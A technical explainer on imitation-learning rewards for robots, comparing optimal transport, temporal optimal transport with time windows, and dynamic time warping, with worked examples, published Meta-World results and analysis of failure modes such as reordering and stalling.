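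The argument also works for columns. If someone shuffled the frames of the demonstration or played the video backwards, every agent would receive the same rewards as before (again leaving ties aside). A video of a door opening would therefore produce the same rewards as its reverse, which shows the door closing.

### Discounting

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so the order of the rewards matters. For a given set of rewards, the discounted sum is largest when the highest rewards come first. Discounting therefore favours visiting well-matched states early, whatever their position in the demonstration, and does not restore the demonstration's order.

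Without the entropy term, the reordered agent has a reward of zero at every step, so its return is zero for any discount factor. With the entropy term at ε = 1, the faithful agent's rewards are −0.119, −0.141, −0.141 and −0.119. The visits to 0 and 3 have slightly higher rewards because these states are at the ends and have fewer close neighbours that draw weight away from the exact match. With γ = 0.9, the faithful agent's discounted return is −0.447. An agent that visits 0, 3, 1, 2 collects the same four rewards with the two higher ones first, so its return is slightly higher, at −0.443, even though its order is wrong.

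When two orders earn the same or nearly the same return, other parts of the training setup determine which one the agent learns. The agent tends to settle on the order it finds first or can perform more easily.

### How imitation methods came to use optimal transport

Researchers became interested in OT for imitation because of problems with adversarial methods such as Ho and Ermon's. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in their objective gives little guidance when the agent and the expert visit entirely different states, as often happens early in training. The Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart those states are. Zhu and colleagues trace one line of work to Xiao and colleagues, who used this distance in 2019 but estimated it with an adversarially trained network.

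Dadashi and colleagues dropped the second network and calculated a transport plan directly. The optimal plan depends on the whole trajectory, so they replaced it with a greedy one that lets the agent receive its reward immediately. Whenever the agent takes a step, the greedy rule moves that step's weight to the nearest demonstrated state-action pairs that still have room, and never revises the decision. If the agent and the demonstration have the same number of steps, the rule matches each step to the nearest demonstrated pair not yet taken. The resulting transport cost is never lower than the optimal one. In their example with three states on a line, the greedy plan has a cost of 7 and the optimal plan has a cost of 5, leaving out the constant weight.

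This greedy method is not exactly invariant to order, because an early step can use up a demonstrated pair that would better match a later step, but this dependence on order is of little use. Suppose the demonstration is (0, 3). An agent that visits 2 and then 3 moves in the demonstrated direction, but its first step is matched to 3, which leaves only 0 for its second, so its average cost is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. An agent that visits 3 and then 2 moves in the wrong direction, yet its average cost is only (0 + 2)/2 = 1. Under exact OT, the cost is 1 in both cases. In the running example, the greedy rule gives the reordered agent a cost of zero, because the exact match for each of its states is still available when it gets there. The rule treats the demonstrated pairs as an unordered pool, so it has no information about which should come first.

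The experiments could hardly have revealed this. Dadashi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, mostly walking, hopping and running, and included expert actions in the distance. They kept only one step in twenty from most demonstrations. With a single demonstration, the simulated humanoid learned to run and scored above 7,000 points, whereas earlier researchers had considered the task solved at 5,000, which corresponds to standing. That is impressive with so little data, but running, like Ho and Ermon's tasks, has no subgoals to put in order.

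Papagiannis and Li's *Sinkhorn Imitation Learning* used Sinkhorn's iterations to match state-action pairs. According to Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, the method measures cosine distances between features from a discriminator trained alongside the agent. The features change during training, but for any fixed set of features the proof above applies to the state-action pairs, so the total does not depend on their order.

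Chang and colleagues simplified this method by dropping the discriminator and the expert actions, and changed it to match pairs of consecutive states. Reordering the states can now change the pairs. Let the distance between two pairs be the distance between their first states plus the distance between their second states. The reordered agent's pairs are (0, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3), and matching them to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3) has an OT cost of 4/3, while the faithful agent's OT cost is still zero. But the proof also applies to pairs. The two orders of visiting the side rooms contain the same pairs, so the OT cost between them is still zero. Zhu and colleagues describe a related method, *Aligned Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, that pairs each state with the state a fixed number of steps later. It has the same kind of limit, over a longer stretch of time.

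The best-known versions on real robots come from Haldar and colleagues. Regularised optimal transport (ROT) uses an OT reward to fine-tune a policy trained by behaviour cloning. "Regularised" refers to keeping the policy near its starting point, not to the entropy term. FISH, which Haldar and colleagues used on their three kinds of robot, keeps the starting policy itself fixed. Both methods compute their rewards by matching encoded camera images, with no restriction on when the matched images occur.

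Luo and colleagues apply the same calculation to fixed datasets. When they have several demonstrations, they solve a separate transport problem for each and keep the rewards from the one that gives the episode the highest return. Choosing the maximum does not make the return depend on order, because the return computed from each demonstration is the same for all orders of the agent's states.

| Method | What it matches | What reordering the matched items does to the total |
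|---|---|---|
| Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning | state-action pairs, greedily | can change it, but without regard to the demonstrated order |
| Sinkhorn Imitation Learning | state-action pairs | nothing, for given features |
| ROT and FISH | encoded images | nothing |
| Luo and colleagues' offline labelling | states | nothing |
| Chang and colleagues | consecutive state pairs | nothing, but reordering single states usually changes the pairs |

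### Two published counterexamples

Fu and colleagues give a three-step counterexample. The demonstration is (o1, o1, o2), in which the expert waits in state o1 and then moves to state o2. An agent that follows (o1, o2, o1) moves to o2 too early and then goes back. Both trajectories contain o1 twice and o2 once, so the agent's OT cost is zero. The reward at every step is also zero, so discounting makes no difference. An agent that never left o1 would have an OT cost of one third of the distance between the two states.

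The example could occur in a robot task. Fu and colleagues count an episode in their robot experiments as a success only if the task is solved at the last step. If o2 is the open door and o1 the closed one, the agent that goes back to o1 fails the task but still gets a perfect reward.

Physical limits on movement don't always prevent reordering, as a counterexample from Huey and colleagues shows. The agent moves through a grid one cell at a time, while the demonstrator can cross several cells in a single step. The distance between two cells is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them. One agent goes round the grid clockwise and reaches the subgoals in the demonstrated order, and another goes counter-clockwise and reaches them in reverse. Both obey the rules of movement and receive the same OT reward.

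One full lap around the ring of rooms, in either direction, is a simpler example of the same kind. A robot arm that can approach a table from either side is a similar case.

### Crossed matches in trained agents

To check whether the reward fails in training and not only in a counterexample, Huey and colleagues examined the transport plans of agents trained on Stick-push, the task with the stick and the water bottle. They found crossed matches, in which the plan pairs an early agent frame with a late demonstration frame, or the reverse. Such a plan can give an agent credit at the start of an episode for resembling the end of the demonstration. Huey and colleagues also report that the OT reward made training difficult and led agents to learn undesirable behaviour in their robot-arm and humanoid tasks.

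Two details of their setup affect how to interpret this result. In the robot-arm tasks, they measured distances over windows of three frames, which puts some local order into the cost matrix, yet the matches still crossed. On the other hand, they used ε = 1 with cosine distances, which never exceed 2, so the factor exp(−c/ε) is at least about 0.14 even for the worst possible match. Some of the crossing may therefore come from blurring by the entropy term rather than from minimizing the transport cost.

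They also illustrate the crossing with one task and do not separately test how much it contributed to the failures. It can't always prevent learning, since their OT agents earned nearly half of the expert's return on average when the demonstrations kept their original pace. The invariance is much better supported, because it follows from the formula. How often the invariance ruins training depends on whether the agent can follow a wrong order and whether that order is easier than the right one.

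Zhu and colleagues reach the same diagnosis in their 2026 survey. They compare OT on a bag of states to checking that two trajectories have similar ingredients without checking when each one appears, and they warn that the plan can match reversed trajectories or trajectories at different speeds. They describe the resulting rewards as noisy. That fits crossed matches, which can change from one episode to the next when frames look alike, for example because the arm is at rest at both the start and the end. It fits reordering less well, because noise tends to average out over many episodes, but the tie between a correct and a reordered trajectory occurs in every episode, so more training doesn't remove it.

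Zhu and colleagues conclude that information about time has to enter through the objects being transported, the distance between them, or the set of allowed plans. Each option breaks a different step of the invariance proof. Chang and colleagues take the first by transporting pairs of states, so reordering the states no longer just rearranges rows. If the distance also depends on the time steps of the two states, moving a row changes the distances its weights multiply. If the plan may only match states at nearby time steps, moving a row can put it where its matches are no longer allowed.

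## Temporal optimal transport: matching within a time window

Temporal optimal transport (TemporalOT) keeps the fixed weights of the OT reward but lets an agent state match only demonstrated states that occur at about the same time. Fu and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, also compute the distances from short runs of frames instead of single frames. Both changes make the reward depend on order. In their experiments on simulated robot-arm tasks, the average success rate rose from about 36 to 61 percent. The method assumes that the agent moves at about the demonstrator's speed.

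Fu and colleagues also had a second problem in mind, which is that under plain OT the reward for a step depends on what the agent does later. Take the demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3) and two agents that both begin with 0, 2. One continues with 1, 3, so each of its states has an exact match and its second step earns a reward of zero. The other continues with 2, 3. It visits 2 twice and never visits 1, so one of the visits to 2 has to match the demonstrated 1, and the second step may earn less than zero. The same step from the same state can then earn two different rewards. Standard reinforcement learning assumes this doesn't happen, and Fu and colleagues suspect that it makes training less stable.

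### Comparing short runs of frames

The context cost replaces the distance between two frames with an average over k_c consecutive frames:

ĉ(i,j) = (1/k_c) Σ_h c(i+h, j+h), where h runs from 0 to k_c − 1

With k_c = 3, the cost of matching the agent's frame 1 to the demonstration's frame 2 is the average of three distances: frame 1 to frame 2, frame 2 to frame 3, and frame 3 to frame 4.

Comparing short runs of consecutive frames helps when single frames are ambiguous. Suppose an arm reaches down to a table and comes back up, so that its height goes 2, 1, 0, 1, 2. The two frames at height 1 are identical, so the distance between them is zero. With k_c = 2, each frame is compared together with the one after it. The pair on the way down is (1, 0) and the pair on the way up is (1, 2), so the average distance between them is 1.

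The context cost already restores some order without any time window. With k_c = 2, the OT cost of the reordered agent 0, 2, 1, 3 rises from zero to 0.5. (At the end of an episode the formula runs out of frames, and this calculation simply repeats the last one.)

But the invariance proof still applies to whole runs of frames. Suppose an agent performs the second half of a 100-frame demonstration before the first half. With k_c = 3, only four of its 100 runs don't appear in the demonstration, two where the halves meet and two at the end of the episode. The other 96 have exact matches, so almost all of the weight is transported at zero cost even though the agent performed the halves in the wrong order.

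The context cost also depends on speed, because it compares the agent's next frame with the demonstration's next frame. In their robot-arm tasks, Huey and colleagues use k_c = 3 for every reward that compares frames, because the averaging smooths out noise in the visual distances. They warn that a longer context could hurt when the agent and the demonstration move at very different speeds.

### Restricting matches to nearby time steps

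The time window is a table M, called a mask, with the same shape as the transport plan:

M_ij = 1 if |i − j| ≤ k_m, and 0 otherwise

With k_m = 10, the agent's frame 50 can match the demonstration's frames 40 to 60. Multiplying every weight w_ij by M_ij gives the masked plan, which is zero everywhere outside the window. Fu and colleagues minimise

Σ_ij M_ij w_ij ĉ(i,j) − ε H(M_ij w_ij)

where H is now the entropy of the masked plan. As in plain OT, every agent state and every demonstrated state carries a weight of 1/T. The agent and the demonstration both have T frames here.

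To solve this, Sinkhorn's iteration needs only a different starting table, K_ij = M_ij exp(−ĉ(i,j)/ε), in which pairs outside the window are zero. Those pairs stay at zero because the iteration only rescales rows and columns. Each agent state's reward is then minus its share of the cost. If there are several demonstrations, Fu and colleagues compute the rewards for each and keep the set with the largest total, as Luo and colleagues do.

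If the window width k_m is large enough to cover the whole demonstration, the mask has no effect. If k_m = 0, the only possible plan matches each agent frame to the demonstrated frame with the same number. The reward then measures how closely the agent keeps up with the video, much like the time-contrastive reward that did badly in Torabi and colleagues' walking and hopping tasks. Because the weights are fixed in advance, the k_m = 0 reward also no longer depends on distant later states.

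Fu and colleagues also mention a causal mask, which lets an agent frame match only demonstrated frames up to the same time step. With fixed equal weights, this mask forces the same matching as k_m = 0. Agent frame 1 can only match demonstrated frame 1 and uses up all of that frame's weight. Agent frame 2 can then only match demonstrated frame 2, and so on for the remaining frames.

A reward with a time window depends on the step number as well as on the agent's state. Being at the first subgoal may earn a high reward at step 10 and a low one at step 80. An agent that sees only its current state cannot predict such a reward, so Huey and colleagues add the fraction of the episode that has elapsed to the agent's input.

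### A discrepancy in the published constraints

The formula above does not specify whether the weight constraints apply to the whole plan w or to the masked plan, and the published descriptions disagree. In the main equation of Fu and colleagues, each row and column of the whole plan must sum to 1/T, but the Lagrangian they use to solve the problem applies this constraint to the masked plan instead. Their conference paper also contains both versions. When restating the method, Huey and colleagues constrain the whole plan, while Dong and colleagues constrain the masked plan.

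The difference matters because the mask also removes costs. If only the whole plan has to satisfy the constraints, weight can sit outside the window, where M_ij = 0 cancels its cost. For a four-step episode with k_m = 1, consider this plan:

- agent step 1 matches demonstrated step 3
- agent step 2 matches demonstrated step 4
- agent step 3 matches demonstrated step 1
- agent step 4 matches demonstrated step 2

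Every row and column has the required total, and every match is two steps off the diagonal, just outside the window, so the transport cost is zero whatever the agent did. A zero-cost matching like this exists for any episode with at least 2k_m + 2 steps, or 22 steps when k_m = 10. Without the entropy term, this version of the problem therefore gives every agent a perfect score in those episodes.

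The entropy term partly hides the flaw. Weight outside the window adds no entropy, while a small weight w inside it changes the objective by w(ĉ + ε log w). With ε = 1, cosine distances of at most 2 and a 100-frame episode, no weight exceeds 0.01, so this change always lowers the objective, and a plan with all its weight inside the window beats one with all of it outside. But this depends on ε and the length of the episode, so it would be an unreliable way to enforce the window.

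Constraining the masked plan avoids the problem because all the weight must then be inside the window, where its distance counts. This is clearly what Fu and colleagues intended. The Sinkhorn iteration in their appendix also follows from the Lagrangian, so it is probably what they ran. They have released their code, so anyone reusing the method can check this first.

A programmer can easily introduce this error by multiplying the cost matrix by M and passing the result to a standard OT solver. This sets all distances outside the window to zero, which biases the solver toward the matches that the mask should forbid. Those distances need to be infinite instead, which is equivalent to setting K_ij to zero.

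### How much order the window enforces

The invariance proof no longer works once the plan is masked, because it relied on moving each agent state together with its row of weights. A row that moves to another time step has a different window, which may exclude some of its old matches.

The table shows the transport cost for several ways of visiting the states of the demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3), computed with single-frame distances and no entropy term.

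| States visited | k_m = 0 | k_m = 1 | k_m = 2 | No window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The reordered agent 0, 2, 1, 3 is one unit away from the demonstration at steps 2 and 3. With k_m = 0, both differences count, so its cost is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. With k_m = 1, its visit to 2 can match the demonstrated 2 one step later, and its visit to 1 can match the demonstrated 1 one step earlier. The cost is then zero, as it was without a window.

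The window does not penalize a reordering if no state moves by more than k_m steps. One state can come k_m steps late and another k_m steps early, so two demonstrated states can occur in reverse order if they are fewer than 2k_m steps apart. Fu and colleagues use k_m = 10, which allows this for states up to 19 steps apart. For example, if an agent has to press a switch and then pull a lever 15 steps later, the window alone does not penalize it for pulling the lever first, as long as each action shifts by at most ten steps.

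The context cost closes only part of this gap. With k_c = 3, it catches two neighbouring frames in the wrong order. But suppose an agent swaps two adjacent blocks of eight frames each. Every frame moves by eight steps, which the window permits, and only the six runs of frames at the edges of the blocks that differ from the demonstration are penalized.

The entropy term blurs these comparisons a little. With ε = 1 and k_m = 1, the faithful agent's cost is 0.34 and the reordered one's is 0.35, which breaks the tie, but by too little to be much use in training. The window reduces the blurring because it keeps weight from spreading to distant frames. At ε = 4 without the window, the faithful agent's cost is 1.04, higher than the cost of 1 for the agent that stands at 1 throughout. A window of k_m = 1 lowers the faithful agent's cost to 0.51 and leaves the other agent's at 1.

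### Results on Meta-World

Fu and colleagues tested TemporalOT on nine Meta-World tasks. The agent had two demonstration videos per task and a million steps of practice, and the goal position changed every episode. In the main experiment, the policy received the simulator's numerical description of the state, and only the reward came from images. They trained five agents per task with different random seeds and evaluated each on 100 episodes at a time, judging success at the last step.

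The experiments compared TemporalOT with plain OT at two discount factors, and with automatic discount scheduling (ADS), which also uses an OT reward but adjusts the discount factor as the agent progresses. TemporalOT used γ = 0.9, k_c = 3 and k_m = 10. The table gives mean success rates in percent. The last column is for the agent trained on the true task reward of 1 or 0.

| Task | OT, γ = 0.99 | OT, γ = 0.9 | ADS | TemporalOT | True reward |
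|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Button-press | 88.8 | 85.2 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 14.0 |
| Door-lock | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 33.4 | 86.2 |
| Door-open | 46.2 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| Hand-insert | 29.0 | 11.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 0.8 |
| Lever-pull | 15.4 | 35.6 | 21.2 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| Push | 14.2 | 7.0 | 17.2 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Stick-push | 0.0 | 48.8 | 20.0 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
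| Window-open | 54.0 | 22.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 | 85.6 |
| Average | 27.8 | 35.5 | 35.9 | 61.1 | 20.8 |

The comparison with OT at γ = 0.9 is the most informative, because both methods use the same discount factor. TemporalOT is ahead on all nine tasks, by 26 points on average. Some of the leads are small, but their consistency makes it unlikely that the average is due to luck. Lowering the discount factor alone helps plain OT a lot on Basketball and Stick-push but hurts it on most other tasks, so it can't replace the time constraint.

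TemporalOT also varied less between seeds. Its standard deviation was at most 12.4 points on any task, while that of ADS exceeded 40 on Basketball and Door-open. On Stick-push, ADS had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 40, as would happen if one agent solved every episode and the other four solved none. The lower averages of the OT methods may therefore partly reflect agents that never discovered how to do the task, rather than agents that did it moderately well.

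On Push, TemporalOT reached only 8.4 percent, compared with 17.2 for ADS and 14.2 for OT at γ = 0.99. Huey and colleagues attribute the task's difficulty to the small size of the object the robot has to push, which makes the distances noisy. The true task reward did far better than TemporalOT on Door-lock (86.2 against 33.4 percent) and Window-open (85.6 against 55.2 percent). An agent can evidently solve these two tasks by random exploration, which makes a direct signal of success more useful than a reward for resembling a video.

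Many of the remaining failures are unrelated to order. In Hand-insert, the robot should push a brown block into a hole in the table, but in a typical failed episode the arm moved to the right place without the block. The block is nearly the same colour as the table, so the image encoder's output barely changes when the block is missing. In failed episodes of other tasks, the arm also followed the demonstrated path but missed the door handle or the stick. A time window cannot correct this, because the frames already look right at the right times.

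Fu and colleagues removed the context cost and the mask in turn to see which was responsible for the improvement, and performance fell in both cases. The mask mattered more on Door-open and the context cost mattered more on Stick-push. This is a little surprising, since Stick-push depends on doing things in order and one would expect the explicit time constraint to matter most there. The context cost may help by separating the approach to the stick from similar-looking frames, or simply by reducing noise. The 26-point gain over plain OT comes from the two components together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the window alone.

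Intermediate values of k_c and k_m worked best. A long context gives too much weight to frames other than the current one. A narrow window makes learning harder because each agent frame has only a few frames to match, and a very wide one reduces the method to plain OT. More demonstrations also improved performance.

When the policy received camera images instead of numerical input from the simulator, TemporalOT still usually learned faster than ADS or reached a higher success rate. Starting from a policy trained by behaviour cloning sped up learning on Door-open, although behaviour cloning requires demonstrations with recorded actions. After 100,000 steps, the agent succeeded in 55.4 percent of episodes with pretraining and 16.6 percent without it. After a million steps, the rates were closer, at 82.0 percent with pretraining and 78.4 percent without it.

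All nine tasks use the same simulator and the same kind of robot arm, so they can't show how widely the method works. But Dong and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about online training, finding that agents learned little or nothing from rewards without temporal constraints.

### The equal-speed assumption

The window is defined by time-step numbers, so it makes sense only if the agent and the demonstrator move at similar speeds. Fu and colleagues stated this assumption and tested it by speeding up the demonstrations, keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. On Basketball, the success rate fell only slightly at double speed, from 94.4 to 91.8 percent, but dropped to 77.2 percent at triple speed and 43.8 percent at quadruple speed.

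If the agent and the demonstration have different lengths, there may be no valid plan under this window. With six agent frames, four demonstrated frames and k_m = 1, the agent's last frame could match only frames 5 to 7 of the demonstration, which don't exist. Huey and colleagues therefore stretch the window along the longer sequence, so that halfway through the episode it is centred on the middle of the demonstration. This allows for an agent that is uniformly slower or faster, but not for pauses or a video that speeds up partway through.

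Huey and colleagues give a second counterexample on their grid, where the demonstrator moves faster than the agent. Here TemporalOT gives more reward to an agent that fails than to one that succeeds. The successful agent makes steady progress and reaches the last subgoal. The slower agent spends two time steps at each of the earlier subgoals and runs out of time before reaching the last one. The transport plan stays close to the diagonal and assigns each subgoal an equal share of the agent's time. The slower agent fits this division better, so it earns more reward.

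A pause in the demonstration has the same effect when the states are points on a line. Suppose the demonstrator pauses at the start and visits 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. An agent that visits 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 completes the task without pausing and stays at the goal. Its distances from the demonstration at the six steps are 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so its average cost is 1. An agent that visits 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 copies the pause and never reaches the goal, but its average cost is only 1/6.

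Widening the window does not change either number. Both agents and the demonstration visit their states in increasing order, so the diagonal matching is optimal even without a window. The problem comes from the fixed weights that TemporalOT takes from plain OT, which require the agent to spend half its time at 0 because the demonstrator did.

In other cases, the window itself causes the problem. Let 1 stand for pressing a button that springs back, and suppose the demonstrator presses it at the fifth of six steps: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. An agent that presses at step 2 instead visits 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Plain OT gives it a cost of zero. With k_m = 1, the two presses are too far apart to match, so each is matched to a frame without a press. Each mismatch has a cost of 1 and each frame has a weight of 1/6, so the total is 2/6. An agent that never presses the button has a mismatch only at the demonstrated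 press, for a total of 1/6. The window has reversed the ranking, so the agent now does better by skipping the essential step than by taking it early. A window of k_m = 3 would fix this case, but it would also permit more reordering.

Trained agents make the same kind of mistake. Huey and colleagues used TemporalOT to train an agent on a video in which a robot latches onto a door handle at normal speed and then opens the door very quickly. The agent opened the door too slowly and ran out of time. They also found that TemporalOT can still match states in the wrong order, depending on the length of the demonstration and the width of the window. They kept k_m = 10 for well-aligned demonstrations and set k_m to about a tenth of the demonstration's length for misaligned ones. Choosing k_m well requires knowing how far the agent's timing will differ from the demonstrator's, which is rarely possible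 before the agent has learned the task.

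## Dynamic time warping: matching in order at any speed

Dynamic time warping (DTW) finds the matching between two sequences that has the smallest total distance and never goes backwards in either one. It has no fixed weights and no time window, the two parts of TemporalOT that depend on speed. An agent can therefore pause or hurry without penalty, as long as it visits the demonstrated states in order. But the agent can also stop partway through the task and receive the penalty only at the end of the episode, when discounting may have made it negligible.

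Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition, and Huey and colleagues cite Sakoe and Chiba's 1978 paper on spoken words as its source. Two recordings of a word contain the same sounds in the same order, but speakers stretch different sounds by different amounts. Pauses in demonstrations cause the same timing problem.

### The rules and the recurrence

DTW describes a matching as a path through the cost matrix, that is, a list of pairs (i, j) in which agent state i matches demonstrated state j. The path has to follow three rules:

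- It starts at (1, 1) and ends at (T, T′), so the two first states match each other and so do the two last states.
- It never goes back, so neither i nor j decreases from one pair to the next.
- It leaves nothing out. Each move increases i, j or both by exactly 1.

Huey and colleagues mention only the first two rules, while Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) list all three in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*. The third is necessary because without it, the path with the smallest total distance could match the first states and the last states and skip everything in between.

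The cost of a path is the sum of the distances between its paired states. In the general reward formula, w_ij is 1 for pairs on the path and 0 for all others. One demonstrated state can match any number of agent steps, and one agent step can match several demonstrated states.

There are 63 possible paths for two sequences of four states and about 1.5 million for two sequences of ten. DTW avoids trying them all by filling in a table D, in which D(i,j) is the cost of the cheapest path from (1, 1) to (i, j):

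D(i,j) = c(i,j) + min{ D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1) }

The table starts with D(1,1) = c(1,1), and entries outside it count as infinite. The recurrence works because every path to (i, j) comes from one of these three neighbours. Two sequences of 125 states each need a table of only 15,625 entries.

For the reordered agent, which visits 0, 2, 1, 3 when the demonstration is (0, 1, 2, 3), the table looks like this:

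| Agent's step | Up to 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, at 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Step 2, at 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Step 3, at 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Step 4, at 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

For example, at step 3 the agent is at 1, so its distance to the demonstrated 1 is zero. The three neighbours of that entry are 2, 1 and 3, and the smallest is 1, so the entry is 0 + 1 = 1. The bottom right corner contains the total distance, which is 2.

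To recover the path, the algorithm starts in that corner and repeatedly moves to the neighbour with the smallest value until it reaches (1, 1). Each agent state then receives minus the sum of its distances on the path:

r_i = −Σ c(i,j), summed over all j for which (i, j) is on the path

The diagonal is one of five paths that tie for the lowest cost, and it gives the rewards 0, −1, −1, 0. Another matches both the agent's 2 and its 1 to the demonstrated 1, then matches its 3 to the demonstrated 2 and 3, which gives the rewards 0, −1, 0, −1. Two correct programs may therefore penalize different steps, although the total is always −2.

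### How the agents compare

| Agent | States visited | Did the task? | OT cost | DTW cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 1, 2, 3 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Stalling, then finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| Skipping | 0, 1, 3, 3 | no | 0.25 | 1 |
| Reordered | 0, 2, 1, 3 | no | 0 | 2 |
| Never finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | no | 5/6 | 3 |
| Looping | 0, 1, 0, 1 | no | 1 | 4 |

(The OT cost is a weighted average and the DTW cost is a sum, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

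DTW gives a perfect score only to the two agents that did the task. The skipping agent has a DTW distance of 1 because the demonstrated 2 must be matched to one of the agent's states, and the nearest are one unit away. The looping agent has a distance of 4, made up of 1 for going back to 0, 1 for missing the demonstrated 2, and 2 for missing the demonstrated 3. An agent that visits all the states in reverse has a DTW distance of 8 but an OT distance of zero.

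With a true distance, the DTW cost is zero only if the two sequences are identical apart from how long they stay in each state. This condition is stricter than the earlier test of order and coverage, which allows detours. An agent that visits 0, 5, 1, 2, 3 passes that test, but its DTW cost is 4 because of the detour.

DTW also ranks the agents correctly in the two cases where TemporalOT ranked the wrong one higher. When the demonstrator pauses at the start and visits 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, the agent that finishes without pausing has a DTW cost of 0, while the agent that copies the pause and never reaches 3 has a cost of 1. In the button example, the agent that presses early has a cost of 0, and the agent that never presses has a cost of 1.

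DTW is also sensitive to the order of events that are far apart in time. Suppose the expert inspects room B and then room C, and the distance between any two different rooms is 1. An agent that inspects C first has a DTW distance of 2 from the expert. Extra waiting in room A doesn't change this, although it caused the methods that match pairs or triples of states to fail.

Matching at any speed is a drawback when duration matters. The robot that glues two parts together could let go after one step instead of nine and still receive a perfect score, as long as the states match.

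### Why stalling is almost free

The agent that never finishes has a DTW cost of 3. Its long stay at 1 adds nothing to this cost, because all of those steps can match the demonstrated 1. The path has to move on to the demonstrated 2 and 3 only at the last step, where their distances are 1 and 2. (Another path with the same cost matches the demonstrated 2 to the second-to-last step instead.) If the agent stood at 1 for another hundred steps, the cost would still be 3, and it would still fall at the end.

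Huey and colleagues train their Meta-World agents with a discount factor of 0.9, in episodes of 125 or 175 steps. At the start of a 125-step episode, a penalty on the last step has a weight of 0.9^124, or about 2 in a million. In a 175-step episode, the weight is about 1 in 100 million. Such a small weight might be one reason an agent doesn't learn to avoid stalling, though Huey and colleagues do not make this calculation.

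The penalty has more weight later in the episode. Ten steps before the end, its weight is 35 percent, which gives the agent a good reason to move on, but by then it may be too late.

Suppose the agent's current state matches the demonstration exactly, but each of the 40 steps left in the task would have a mismatch of 0.01 because the agent's imitation is imperfect. At the last moment from which the agent could still finish, the discounted penalty is about 0.10 for moving on and only 3 × 0.9^39, or about 0.05, for standing still. Before that moment, standing still has an even larger advantage. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stand still for the whole episode.

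A higher discount factor helps. Huey and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and 120 steps in their humanoid tasks, so a last-step penalty keeps about 30 percent of its value. But even without discounting, the agent that stalls and then finishes gets the same total penalty as the faithful one, so the DTW reward never favors finishing sooner.

The length of the demonstration also affects when the penalty falls. If many demonstrated frames remain when the agent stalls, the path can match them all to the last step or spread them over as many final steps as there are frames left, for the same total penalty. A program that prefers diagonal moves in a tie will spread them out, so some of the penalty falls earlier. In the main Meta-World experiments of Huey and colleagues, however, the demonstrations are too short for the penalty to spread far. They keep the first fifth at normal speed and speed up the rest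 by five to ten times, so a 125-frame demonstration shrinks to between 35 and 45 frames. An agent that stalls at the end of the normal-speed part is therefore penalized in at most the last 10 to 20 steps. Even 20 steps before the end, the discount weight is only about 16 in a million.

Huey and colleagues show that, without discounting, an agent in their grid world that gets stuck at the second subgoal receives the same DTW reward as one that progresses steadily through all the subgoals. They conclude that stalling is a local optimum that can trap training.

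It may seem odd that the rewards are equal, since the fixed endpoint should make the stuck agent pay for the subgoals it missed. But the successful agent can have costs too, if it has to pass through states that the demonstration leaves out. Take the demonstration (0, 1, 5) and agents that can move only one unit per step:

- An agent that walks 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 pays 1 at 2, 2 at 3 and 1 at 4, for a total of 4.
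- An agent that visits 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 pays nothing until its last step, which has to match the demonstrated 5 at a distance of 4.

Without discounting, both agents have a total cost of 4. With γ = 0.9, the walking agent's discounted cost is 2.92 and the stuck agent's is 2.36, so the stuck agent earns more reward. If the gap is larger than four units, the stuck agent earns more even without discounting. The walking agent incurs a cost at every step between the two demonstrated states, so its total cost grows roughly with the square of the gap, while the stuck agent's grows linearly.

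In Huey and colleagues' Meta-World comparison, agents trained on the DTW reward earned on average only about 1 percent of the expert's return. Stalling may help explain this result. The arithmetic shows that the reward permits stalling, but not that stalling caused all of these failures. Noisy image distances could also have contributed, as could changes in which steps receive the penalty when paths tie.

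### Limiting the path or freeing its ends

Several variants of DTW change which paths are allowed. The Sakoe-Chiba band permits only pairs with |i − j| ≤ w for some width w, much like the time window in TemporalOT. The path still can't go backwards within the band, so with w = 1 the reordered agent's DTW distance is 2, whereas its TemporalOT distance with the same window width is 0.

A band also makes stalling lower the reward sooner. If an agent stops at the 20th frame of a 100-frame demonstration and w = 10, its step 31 can no longer match frame 20. From then on, its distance to later frames lowers its reward, many steps before the episode ends.

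In exchange, the band brings back the assumption of similar speed. In the example where the demonstrator pauses at the start, a band of w = 1 gives a DTW distance of 3 for the agent that finishes without pausing and only 1 for the agent that copies the pause and never finishes. A band of w = 2 corrects this, but the right width is as hard to choose in advance as TemporalOT's window. The band must also be at least as wide as the difference in length between the two sequences, or no path can reach the corner.

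Open-ended DTW lets the path stop at any demonstrated state. All of the agent's steps must still match something, but the rest of the demonstration can remain unmatched, so the cost is the smallest entry in the last row of the table:

min_j D(T,j)

A free end lets a program score an unfinished episode, so it can compute a reward after every step. If the end were fixed, the latest state of an agent that had done the first half of the demonstration perfectly would have to be matched to the whole second half.

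Subsequence DTW also lets the path start at any demonstrated state without penalty. It finds the part of a long demonstration that best fits a short piece of the agent's behaviour.

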